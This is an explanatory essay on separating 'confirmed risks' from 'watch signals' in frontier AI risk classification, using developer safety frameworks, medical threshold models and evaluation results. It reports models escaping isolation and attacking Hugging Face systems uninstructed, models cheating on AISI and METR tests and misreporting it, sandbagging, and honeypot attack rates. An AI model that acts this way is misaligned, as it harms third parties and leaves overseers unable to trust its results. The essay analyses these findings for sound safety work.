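# Confirmed risks and watch signals in AI risk classification

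## What "confirmed risk" and "watch signal" mean

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and use the results to decide how cautiously to proceed. Some results are inconclusive. Suppose a developer gives a new model an automated screening test on laboratory work with dangerous viruses, with questions such as why a culture failed and what to change on the next attempt. The developer expects a middling score, but the model answers nearly everything correctly. Nobody yet knows whether the model could coach a beginner through the real work. It may have met similar questions during training, or its answers may be sound but a beginner would still lack the manual skill to carry them out.

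The developer can classify this result using two tiers, confirmed risks and watch signals. A risk is confirmed when the evidence meets a stated standard for showing that the system has what a specified path to severe harm requires, even if no harm has happened. A watch signal is evidence that such a risk may be present or near. It is too strong to dismiss but doesn't meet the standard for confirmation. The surprising score is a watch signal. Further work may confirm the risk, or may make it so unlikely that the developer can close the matter, which is called clearing the signal.

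Neither "confirmed risk" nor "watch signal" is a standard term. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the published safety policies of twelve developers. Nine of them set levels of ability that would pose severe risk. Google DeepMind calls these "Critical Capability Levels", while Microsoft grades risk from low to critical and Meta from moderate to critical. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the forefront, uses "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" and "Hazardous Capability Thresholds", which are perhaps the closest in wording. None of these labels matches the two tiers well, mostly because they grade how dangerous an ability would be, not how strong the evidence is that a model has it.

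A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a system could contribute to a specified harm. It describes who would act, what they currently lack, and which missing piece the system would supply. A developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm, such as access limits, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy).

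To learn whether a model is past a threshold, testers have to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools, training and computing effort, a process called elicitation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use the model's highest settings, the best supporting software they have, and a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would try to get the same. OpenAI still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

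### Severity, evidence and timing

Someone who says an AI model poses a "high risk" may mean that the harm would be terrible, that the model can almost certainly cause it, or that the danger is close. Any one of these can easily be true without the others.

Severity is how large a harm would be if it happened. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In April 2026, Google added a lower class for harm that is "significant but not severe". A developer can decide where a scenario falls on this scale before training any model.

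Strength of evidence is how well the observations support the claim that this particular model has what the scenario requires. It is easy to confuse with likelihood. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened at Oxford, defines its tiers by expected harm, which combines likelihood with severity. In its example, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. But a figure of 1% can come from decades of accident records or from one analyst's guess, and the system lands in the same tier either way. To address this, the memo proposes a safety buffer, a margin that keeps borderline systems out of too low a tier and widens where measurement is poor or the stakes are high. The buffer is sensible, but a reader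 who sees only the tier cannot tell whether a system was placed there because of strong evidence or because of a wide margin.

Even if there is excellent evidence that today's model lacks a dangerous ability, its successor may have that ability in four months.

OpenAI's recent models show that the severity of a risk and the evidence for it can vary independently. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, which roughly means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level. The potential harm was the same in both statements, and only the evidence had changed. A finding about a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, concerns a much less severe harm: errors in a model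 that OpenAI recommends for jobs such as copying invoices into accounting software. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI gave Terra prompts that tend to induce errors, and the model erred on 16.7% of them at its lowest reported effort and 4.3% at maximum effort.

| | Evidence still unsettled | Evidence meets the developer's standard |
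|---|---|---|
| **Severe harm** | Astra in August 2026: results strong enough that Critical cyber capability remained possible | Astra on 1 September 2026: the developer's judgement that the model meets the Critical threshold |
| **Lesser harm** | An invented case: a few customers complain that an assistant swaps digits on invoices, and nobody has counted how often | Terra's error rate on error-inducing prompts, 4.3% at maximum effort |

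When "high risk" describes severity, it refers to the top row of this grid, while "confirmed" refers to the right column. Both tiers are in the top row, with the watch signal on the left and the confirmed risk on the right. Someone who called Astra "high risk" in August was right about the stakes but hadn't said whether the risk was proven. OpenAI measured the error rate at the bottom right precisely, though on its own internal benchmark, and the result is no reason to halt a model's training.

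The Critical threshold comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the wording may change. OpenAI was still designating models as Critical when it released Terra in October.

### Three kinds of watch signal

Something is missing from every watch signal, but not always the same thing.

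Developers often have weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, as in the virus test. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores fixed in advance at which a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the result needs a "deep dive", which might mean probing by human experts or a laboratory study. A score awaiting a deep dive is a watch signal, though OpenAI does not use that term, because it is still uncertain whether the model has the ability that the threshold describes.

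Evidence of a precursor ability can be excellent and still show less than the threat model requires. METR notes that OpenAI found two of its older models, o1-preview and o1-mini, able to help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. OpenAI's current High threshold in biology concerns novices, people with only a basic technical background. Experts can spot bad advice and fill in what the model leaves out, which novices mostly cannot. So a developer could establish beyond dispute that a model helps experts and still not know whether a novice would make any progress with it.

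Google's framework includes a Stealth and Situational Awareness level for a model that can work out relevant details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight, to the point where "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". If a model clearly met this definition, it would be certain that Google could not rule out the harm. Under the two tiers, that is a well-documented watch signal for loss of control, and reaching a named level does not make it a confirmed risk.

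A forecast concerns a model or version that does not exist yet. The current model may fall below the threshold on every test while the pace of progress suggests that a successor will pass the threshold before the next round of testing. Google DeepMind designed its alert thresholds for this situation. OpenAI asks for extreme caution with models that have reached Critical capability and with those "forecasted to reach" it. Caputo and colleagues would start before training, with a prediction based on the model's planned computing power, data and design. The prediction would put the model in a preliminary tier, and some protections, such as those against theft of the weights, would begin at once. Tests at intermediate points in training would then show whether the prediction was reasonable. Caputo and colleagues warn that such predictions will be less reliable for models specialised in fields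 like biology, and for reasoning models, which gain ability by using more computation on each answer.

The distinction is useful because each kind requires different work. Better testing of the same skill can settle a doubtful score, but it does little for a precursor ability, where somebody has to examine the steps that remain between that ability and the harm. The main responses to a forecast are to schedule the next test earlier and to start on safeguards that take a long time to build.

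### What exactly is confirmed

Calling a risk "confirmed" requires specifying what was confirmed. It may be a capability, a propensity, a safeguard failure or a harm that has already happened, and these support quite different conclusions.

A capability is what a system can do when competently prompted and equipped. A propensity is how often it does something under given conditions without being asked to. For example, a locksmith can open a stranger's front door but rarely does so without being asked. Which of the two matters depends on the threat model. If the danger is that a criminal will use the model to attack a hospital network, the model needs only the capability, because the criminal supplies the intent. If the danger is that the model will act against its operators unprompted, it needs the propensity as well.

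Developers' rules consider both capability and propensity, though unevenly. Google may accept the misalignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions) from a model at the Stealth level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm. OpenAI defines sandbagging (performing differently on a test than under real conditions, which spoils the result) as an "ability and propensity". Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, developers should define risk tiers by capability and may also include propensity. The definition of a confirmed risk is fairly strict, so if a path to harm requires both, confirming only the capability leaves the risk a watch signal.

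A model's ability to do damage and its tendency to go beyond its task can also move in opposite directions. Terra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, did not. But according to Help Net Security, OpenAI says Terra is more likely than its predecessor to stay within the scope of its task. A single risk score would average the two and hide this difference.

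One event can confirm several things at once. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models running with reduced safeguards got past their isolation controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed the models to target those systems. The event confirmed an uninstructed behaviour, a safeguard failure and an actual harm, though one far less severe than thousands of deaths.

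A risk can be confirmed before it has caused any harm. OpenAI makes this point about unprecedented dangers, which may require significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred. If a developer waited for the first engineered epidemic before calling the risk confirmed, the label would come too late to prompt safeguards against that epidemic.

### Before and after safeguards

A risk confirmed in a model can still be acceptable in the finished product once mitigations are in place. Google distinguishes an inherent risk assessment, which covers what the model could contribute to harm without mitigations, from a residual risk assessment, which covers the risk that remains with them.

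Terra shows how a company can confirm a risk and still release the model. OpenAI's April 2025 rules call for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI judged Terra to meet the threshold, kept the protections it had built for Astra, and released the model to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to outside developers. These decisions are consistent because OpenAI confirmed the risk as it stood before safeguards and accepted the risk that remained after them. An outsider who doubts the release should ask about the protections, since the capability is not in dispute.

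Residual risk depends on more than the model itself. Google also considers how well the mitigations work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other public models can already do. A small private trial might therefore be acceptable when a general release would not be. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with few protections, Google's own release adds less to the total danger. That makes the release easier to accept, even though the inherent risk of Google's model is unchanged and the world has become less safe.

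Caputo and colleagues instead let mitigations move a system into a lower tier. This is consistent for tiers that measure expected harm, but doing the same for confirmed risks would lose information, because safeguards are easier to lose than capabilities. Anyone who steals a model's weights may be able to remove the protections trained into it. They concede that attackers can currently get around mitigations, so an extremely capable system might be unacceptable whatever safeguards its developer adds. It seems better to let "confirmed" describe the model without its safeguards and to record any decision to accept the risk separately, with the reasons for it.

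Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its refusals, that seems to work on a system whose dangerous capability was confirmed months ago. The capability doesn't need to be investigated again. The report is a watch signal about the safeguards, and the earlier decision to accept the risk is in question until someone checks whether the jailbreak works.

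## When two tiers lead to better decisions than one

A developer checking a reported jailbreak or a surprising test score still has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. If it treats a dangerous model as safe (a miss), people may get hurt. If it treats a harmless model as dangerous (a false alarm), it pays for unnecessary safeguards, delays useful work and turns away honest users such as vaccine researchers. A developer could prevent all misses by treating every model as dangerous, or all false alarms by treating every model as safe, but any workable rule has to trade one error against the other.

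The developer can also look for more evidence before it decides. Testing takes time and money, but it may be worth doing if the result could change the decision. If "confirmed" is the only tier, evidence short of confirmation counts the same as no evidence, so the classification gives the developer no reason to look further.

### Precedents in medicine and statistics

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that the patient has it. Below the "testing" threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat at once and spare the patient the risks of the test. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide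 whether to treat. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is, and on how much good or harm the treatment does.

When no further test is available, a single threshold remains. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give Pauker and Kassirer's formula for it:

threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If B is nine times H, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%.

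*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter on applying probability to medical decisions, describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start anti-clotting drugs even if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%. That threshold implies they think the benefit of treating a patient who has a clot is 9 to 19 times the harm of treating one who doesn't. They would treat the clot without confirmation, but presumably none of them would record it as confirmed in the patient's notes.

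The chapter also advises doctors to order a test only when the result could change what they do. A man with typical angina, a chest pain closely linked to exertion, has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. A normal exercise test lowers this only to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at a much lower probability, so the test wouldn't help them decide whether to treat him.

During the Second World War, statisticians took up the question of when to stop testing, after a navy captain objected that long firing trials were wasteful. He argued that a seasoned ordnance officer might see after a few hundred rounds that there was no need to finish. The problem, which Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis worked on as analysts at Columbia University, led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis, as Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*.

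*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) defined a sequential test as one with a rule for deciding, after every observation, whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or make another observation. In Wald's best-known version, the investigator tracks how much better one hypothesis explains the data than its rival, and stops when this score passes an upper or a lower bound. In a companion paper from the same year, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald left the investigator to decide what risks of a wrong decision to accept. With a 5% risk of each error, testing stops once the data favour one side by about 19 to 1. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

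The middle zone in both methods resembles a watch signal, but neither method gives much guidance on what to do during testing. A batch of shells can sit in a warehouse, and Pauker and Kassirer's patient goes untreated until the result arrives. But an AI model may already be in public use, and a laboratory study of its capabilities may take months. A developer therefore needs interim safeguards as well as more tests.

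### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous biological capability. It runs a screening test that catches 90% of models with the capability and wrongly flags 20% of those without it.

Among 1,000 such models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. A third of the 270 flagged models would be dangerous, so a positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 33%. A negative result lowers it to 1.4%, because 10 of the 730 unflagged models would be dangerous.

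The positive result puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 33%. That makes it a watch signal, so the developer runs an independent follow-up test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A second positive raises the probability to 95%, while a negative lowers it to 9%, close to what it was before the first test.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answers more quickly. It multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how often dangerous models get a result divided by how often harmless models do. A positive screening result has a ratio of 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), and a positive follow-up has a ratio of 40. Together they give a ratio of 180 in favour of the capability, far above Wald's bound of 19. The screening result alone is below the bound, so testing would continue under his rule.

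To choose safeguards, the developer also needs to estimate the losses from the harm and from the safeguards. Suppose the harm causes a loss of 20 units if the model has the capability and the developer does nothing. Partial safeguards, such as limiting access to vetted customers, cause a loss of 0.5 units and halve the expected harm. Full safeguards, such as keeping the model off the market, cause a loss of 4 units and remove 95% of the expected harm. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, the expected losses are as follows.

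| Safeguards | Cost if the capability is absent | Cost if it is present | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20p |
| Partial | 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 + 10p |
| Full | 4 | 5 | 4 + p |

Doing nothing and using partial safeguards cost the same when 20p = 0.5 + 10p, which gives p = 5%. Partial and full safeguards cost the same when 0.5 + 10p = 4 + p, which gives p = 39%. The developer should therefore do nothing below 5%, use partial safeguards from 5% to 39%, and use full safeguards above that.

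With the probability at 33% after the positive screening result, the expected loss is 3.8 with partial safeguards, 4.3 with full safeguards and 6.7 with none. A developer that waits for confirmation before doing anything therefore chooses the worst of the three options. Treating the score as proof is a smaller mistake, because it leads to full safeguards, which have an expected loss only 0.5 higher than partial ones.

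The follow-up test is also worth running, because a positive result would lead the developer to switch to full safeguards. Including that possibility lowers the expected loss from 3.8 to 2.4 units, so the test is worth up to 1.4 units, as long as the result arrives before most of the harm could happen.

### Acting before confirmation

If the harm were 200 units instead of 20 and nothing else changed, partial safeguards would become worthwhile at 0.5% and full safeguards at 3.9%.

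| Results so far | Probability of the capability | Best safeguards if the harm costs 20 | Best safeguards if the harm costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 10% | Partial | Full |
| Screening negative | 1.4% | None | Partial |
| Screening positive | 33% | Partial | Full |
| Screening positive, follow-up negative | 9% | Partial | Full |
| Both positive | 95% | Full | Full |

At 33%, the expected loss is now 67 for doing nothing, 34 for partial safeguards and 7 for full safeguards. The developer should apply full safeguards at once, even though the evidence is no stronger than it was when partial safeguards were enough. This is the reasoning behind precautionary classification, in which a developer applies a higher tier's safeguards before confirming that the system belongs in that tier.

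Labeling the evidence and choosing safeguards are therefore separate decisions. A developer that ties them together has two bad options when a risk has a 33% chance of being real. It can withhold safeguards because it hasn't confirmed the risk, or it can call the risk confirmed to justify the safeguards. If it chose the second option, two in three such "confirmed" risks would turn out not to exist, and people would soon stop believing the label.

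One objection to acting early is that a large enough harm seems to justify any precaution. If the harm costs 2,000, full safeguards are worthwhile from a probability of 0.4%, so the developer would apply them even after a negative screening test. The objection is fair if the calculation counts the harm in full but omits most of the cost of the safeguards. For example, keeping a capable model off the market may mean losing the medical research it would have supported. If the harm costs 200 and full safeguards cost 40 instead of 4, they are worthwhile only above a probability of 44%.

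Nobody can estimate the harm from an engineered epidemic with much confidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls cost–benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and describes an alternative from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures. This approach suits the example. At 33%, full safeguards beat partial ones whenever the harm exceeds about 23 units, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether it would be 50, 200 or 2,000.

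Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, reverse Pauker and Kassirer's formula for similar reasons. They start from the probability and calculate how much worse under-acting must be than over-acting to justify action. At 20%, the ratio is 4 to 1. In a choice between full safeguards and none, it would be 2 to 1 at 33% and 72 to 1 at 1.4%. A company board can say whether a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm without assigning a value to either. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* similarly suggests asking doctors how many patients they would send for a biopsy to find one cancer. A developer could ask how many harmless models it would delay to stop one dangerous release.

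The calculation must also keep probability and harm separate. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that when doctors define a disease by the very outcome they want to prevent, the standard model counts that outcome twice. A developer would make the same error by calling a model dangerous because its expected harm was high, then multiplying the probability of being "dangerous" by the harm again.

### When both tests share a flaw

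The jump from 33% to 95% depends on the two tests being independent. This means that a harmless model wrongly flagged by one test is no more likely than any other harmless model to be wrongly flagged by the other. Suppose that half of the false alarms on the screening test come from models that memorised published laboratory protocols, and that the follow-up test draws on the same protocols. Those models will test positive on both without being able to help anyone in a laboratory. The follow-up then wrongly flags 51% of the harmless models that reach it, up from 2%, and a second positive raises the probability only to 44%. If both tests always gave the same result, the probability would stay at 33% however many times the developer repeated them.

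Shared flaws can also hide a danger. If the tests were independent, two negatives would lower the probability to 0.3%, low enough to go without safeguards even if the harm costs 200. But if the screening test missed dangerous models because they deliberately underperformed, and they do the same on the follow-up, the developer learns almost nothing from the second negative. The true probability is still 1.4%, where partial safeguards are worth their cost. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses information theory to make the general point that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that strategy, and combining them can reveal no more than the strategy allows.

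Medical researchers can check whether two tests are independent by giving both tests and a definitive procedure to many patients, then seeing whether the accuracy of the second test depends on the result of the first. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* notes that researchers seldom do this. The check is harder for AI developers, who have few models to compare and often no definitive procedure, so they should be wary of any high probability that rests on several similar tests.

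Safeguards that work whatever the model's true ability are valuable here. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety argument for an AI coding agent. If the agent deliberately underperformed, every statement about its capability would contain an error of unknown size, so the argument relies on inspecting the code the agent produces and on physical safeguards.

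### One line, a probability or more tiers

A developer who accepts all this might still prefer a single threshold, a published probability, or more than two tiers.

A single threshold with a fixed consequence for crossing it leaves a company less room to stall. With two tiers, a company under commercial pressure can keep an awkward result as a watch signal for months by repeatedly asking for one more test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders struggle to compare companies' current thresholds or to check whether a model has crossed them, and that a company with a loose threshold puts pressure on its rivals to loosen theirs. The paper proposes a common minimum standard and a shared way of measuring it, so that auditors could check compliance and any company could set a stricter threshold. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it would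 base the minimum on expected harm: the number of attempts per year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success, minus the harm that would have happened without AI.

The proposal would make companies easier to compare, but the measurements it needs aren't ready. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, but the 90% interval for that estimate runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other cyber inputs, including attack volumes and success rates, as illustrative, and in biology they found too little evidence to set any number. Written thresholds can also leave companies discretion. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), company thresholds often fail to specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. Many also compare a new model with earlier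 AI systems, so danger can grow gradually without any single model standing out. The complaint about stalling still seems right for a two-tier system that sets no deadlines or duties for open signals.

A published probability preserves more information than a label. The results at 9% and 33% might both be watch signals, yet at a harm of 25 units the first warrants partial safeguards and the second full ones. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* recommends probabilities over words like "probably" and "possibly" partly because a number can be used directly in Bayes' theorem. A developer that has a sound number should publish it along with the label.

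A developer often won't have a precise probability to report. The example works because the error rates are known, but nobody has run a biological screening test on hundreds of AI models whose true abilities were already established. Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. "Watch signal" is vaguer than "33%", but a developer can defend it when the plausible range is 15% to 60%.

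More tiers would allow finer responses. The example already has three levels of safeguards, and a real developer might have ten. Caputo and colleagues suggest a scheme might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", with the number of tiers depending partly on how much risk society will tolerate. They also describe a risk budget, under which a company may choose any mix of measures that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Both ideas suit safeguards well, because safeguards vary widely in strength and price.

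Evidence is harder to divide into fine levels than safeguards are. If a developer can place a probability only between 15% and 60%, it would have no way to choose between five tiers within that range. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may try to game the definitions in a classification to reduce their regulatory burden, and each boundary gives them another definition to game. It seems better to keep a few labels for evidence and as many levels of safeguards as the developer can use.

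### What the label adds

Even when probability and cost determine the safeguards, the label helps the developer decide what to do next. When the harm costs 200, the developer applies full safeguards whether the probability is 33% or 95%. At 95%, more tests of the capability are unlikely to be worth much, and the money would be better spent checking that the safeguards hold. At 33%, the developer may be paying 4 units to contain a model that is probably harmless, and only further testing can show whether it must keep paying. Calling the 33% result a watch signal keeps that question open after the immediate danger has passed.

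The label also helps people whose stakes differ from the developer's. A developer chooses safeguards based on its own estimate of the harm and losses from delay. A hospital or government may assess both differently. If it knows whether the risk is confirmed or still a watch signal, it can apply its own thresholds.

Finally, the developer needs to know when it may relax the safeguards. With the harm at 200, one negative follow-up after the positive screening result leaves the probability at 9%, so the developer keeps full safeguards. A second independent negative of the same quality would bring it to 2%, and the developer could step down to partial safeguards. If the probability started at 95%, the developer would need four such negatives in a row to do the same, and by then it ought to investigate what was wrong with the earlier positives. For a confirmed risk, the more realistic way to relax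 one safeguard is to show that others keep the risk low enough without it.

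## What tests and observed behaviour can show

Developers rarely know the error rates of their tests, so they have to judge a result by asking what else could have produced it. A model might fail a test because the testers stopped too early, or pass because it had seen the answers.

### Automated tests

An automated benchmark is a set of tasks that a computer can score. Developers can run benchmarks on every new model, which makes them useful for screening. In the most demanding ones, called cyber ranges, a model spends hours attacking a simulated computer network on its own.

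The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a cybersecurity simulation called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. In December 2026, AISI announced that two had, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

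Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the successes, because the score is the same whether the model lacks the ability or the testers didn't bring it out. A time limit alone can cause a failure. The median run for GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, it would have recorded a failure more than half the time for a model that always succeeded. In separate work, AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability. AISI considers even the Astra results a minimum, because better supporting software or a human guiding the agent might improve them.

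A low score helps rule out a capability only if the testers tried about as hard as a determined attacker would. Anyone relying on a low score should ask how large the testers' budget was and whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

High scores can also mislead if a model has already seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws, but those flaws and their solutions may have been in its training data. Because of this concern, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol, so memory is unlikely to explain its whole lead. But with only 20 items, a single lucky success raises the score by five percentage points.

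A test can also be easier than its designers intended. An error in Zero Energy's router gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had planned. The range also had no human defenders, and one of Windows' standard protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The runs confirm that these models can take over a small, hardened network from a favourable starting position when nobody is defending it. A threat model for a hospital with a competent security team involves more steps. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged similar caution but also considered the result a significant step up.

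Tests with several levels of difficulty are more informative than a single pass mark. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware in which Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. A developer can see from these results that the model improved and that it still can't solve the hardest challenges, whereas a perfect score would show only that the test was too easy.

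### When a model cheats on the test

Some models get high scores by exploiting the test. Every model that AISI checked for this tried to cheat, which AISI defines as taking actions outside the scope of the task. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the models did this without being prompted, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. They didn't reliably report the cheating when asked, so testers who rely on a model's own account will sometimes credit it with a task it didn't solve.

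METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June (METR, 2026), shows how much this can distort a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

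| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the suite's reliable range |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting the runs as failures, METR's standard method, assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, when it may just have taken a shortcut. Counting them as successes treats finding an answer as equal to working it out. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

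METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends on Sol being a fairly typical new model, because the trend would be a poor guide to a model that broke from it.

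The same runs are much better evidence of Sol's behaviour than of its capability. They leave its capability uncertain by a factor of more than 20, but confirm that it cheats on tests of this kind. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often Sol cheats, so the rate may not carry over to other settings.

### Experts and novices

In an expert-led assessment, specialists give the model a difficult problem in their field and check what it produces. OpenAI used such assessments alongside benchmarks to judge Astra's cyber capability. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

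A success like this is strong evidence because the model can't have memorised an unknown flaw, and the experts can verify that the attack works. One genuine success confirms that the model can do it at least sometimes. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't, since a different team with another week might have succeeded. Outsiders also have trouble checking the work because the details they would need are often too dangerous to publish.

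A model that helps experts may still be of little use to novices. The direct way to measure how much it helps novices is to compare some who use it with others who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison among 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

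Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a large effect, so this result doesn't prove that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

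Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a modest handicap, no effect, and a gain of more than two and a half times, but the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, which is consistent with a benefit.

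For the core sequence alone, the pooled interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, this interval implies that between 5% and 16% would succeed with AI. Whether that range is tolerable depends on the threat model, especially on how many people would try.

Elicitation was a problem in this trial too. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, which a beginner may not notice. If the threat model concerns an untrained novice, the trial should include these difficulties, because a real novice would have them too. But the trial probably understates the danger from a patient person who spends months learning to use the tools.

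The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled an untrained novice's success on a typical task. It can't show whether they raised it by half, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case from the most advanced models. For the developer whose new model did surprisingly well on the virus test, the trial is a good reason to doubt that high scores turn into laboratory success. But it studied older models, so it isn't enough to dismiss the signal.

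### Two tests of Astra's behaviour

Behavioural tests measure a model's propensity to do something wrong without being asked. Testers repeatedly put the model in a situation where it could do so and count how often it does. OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its task and got opposite results.

After its models compromised systems at Hugging Face, OpenAI tested models on the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark. It also planted "honeypots", easier targets in the surrounding test equipment that the models had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 55.4% rate of substantial attacks on the honeypots for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Astra. OpenAI had reported 56% for Sol on 1 September.

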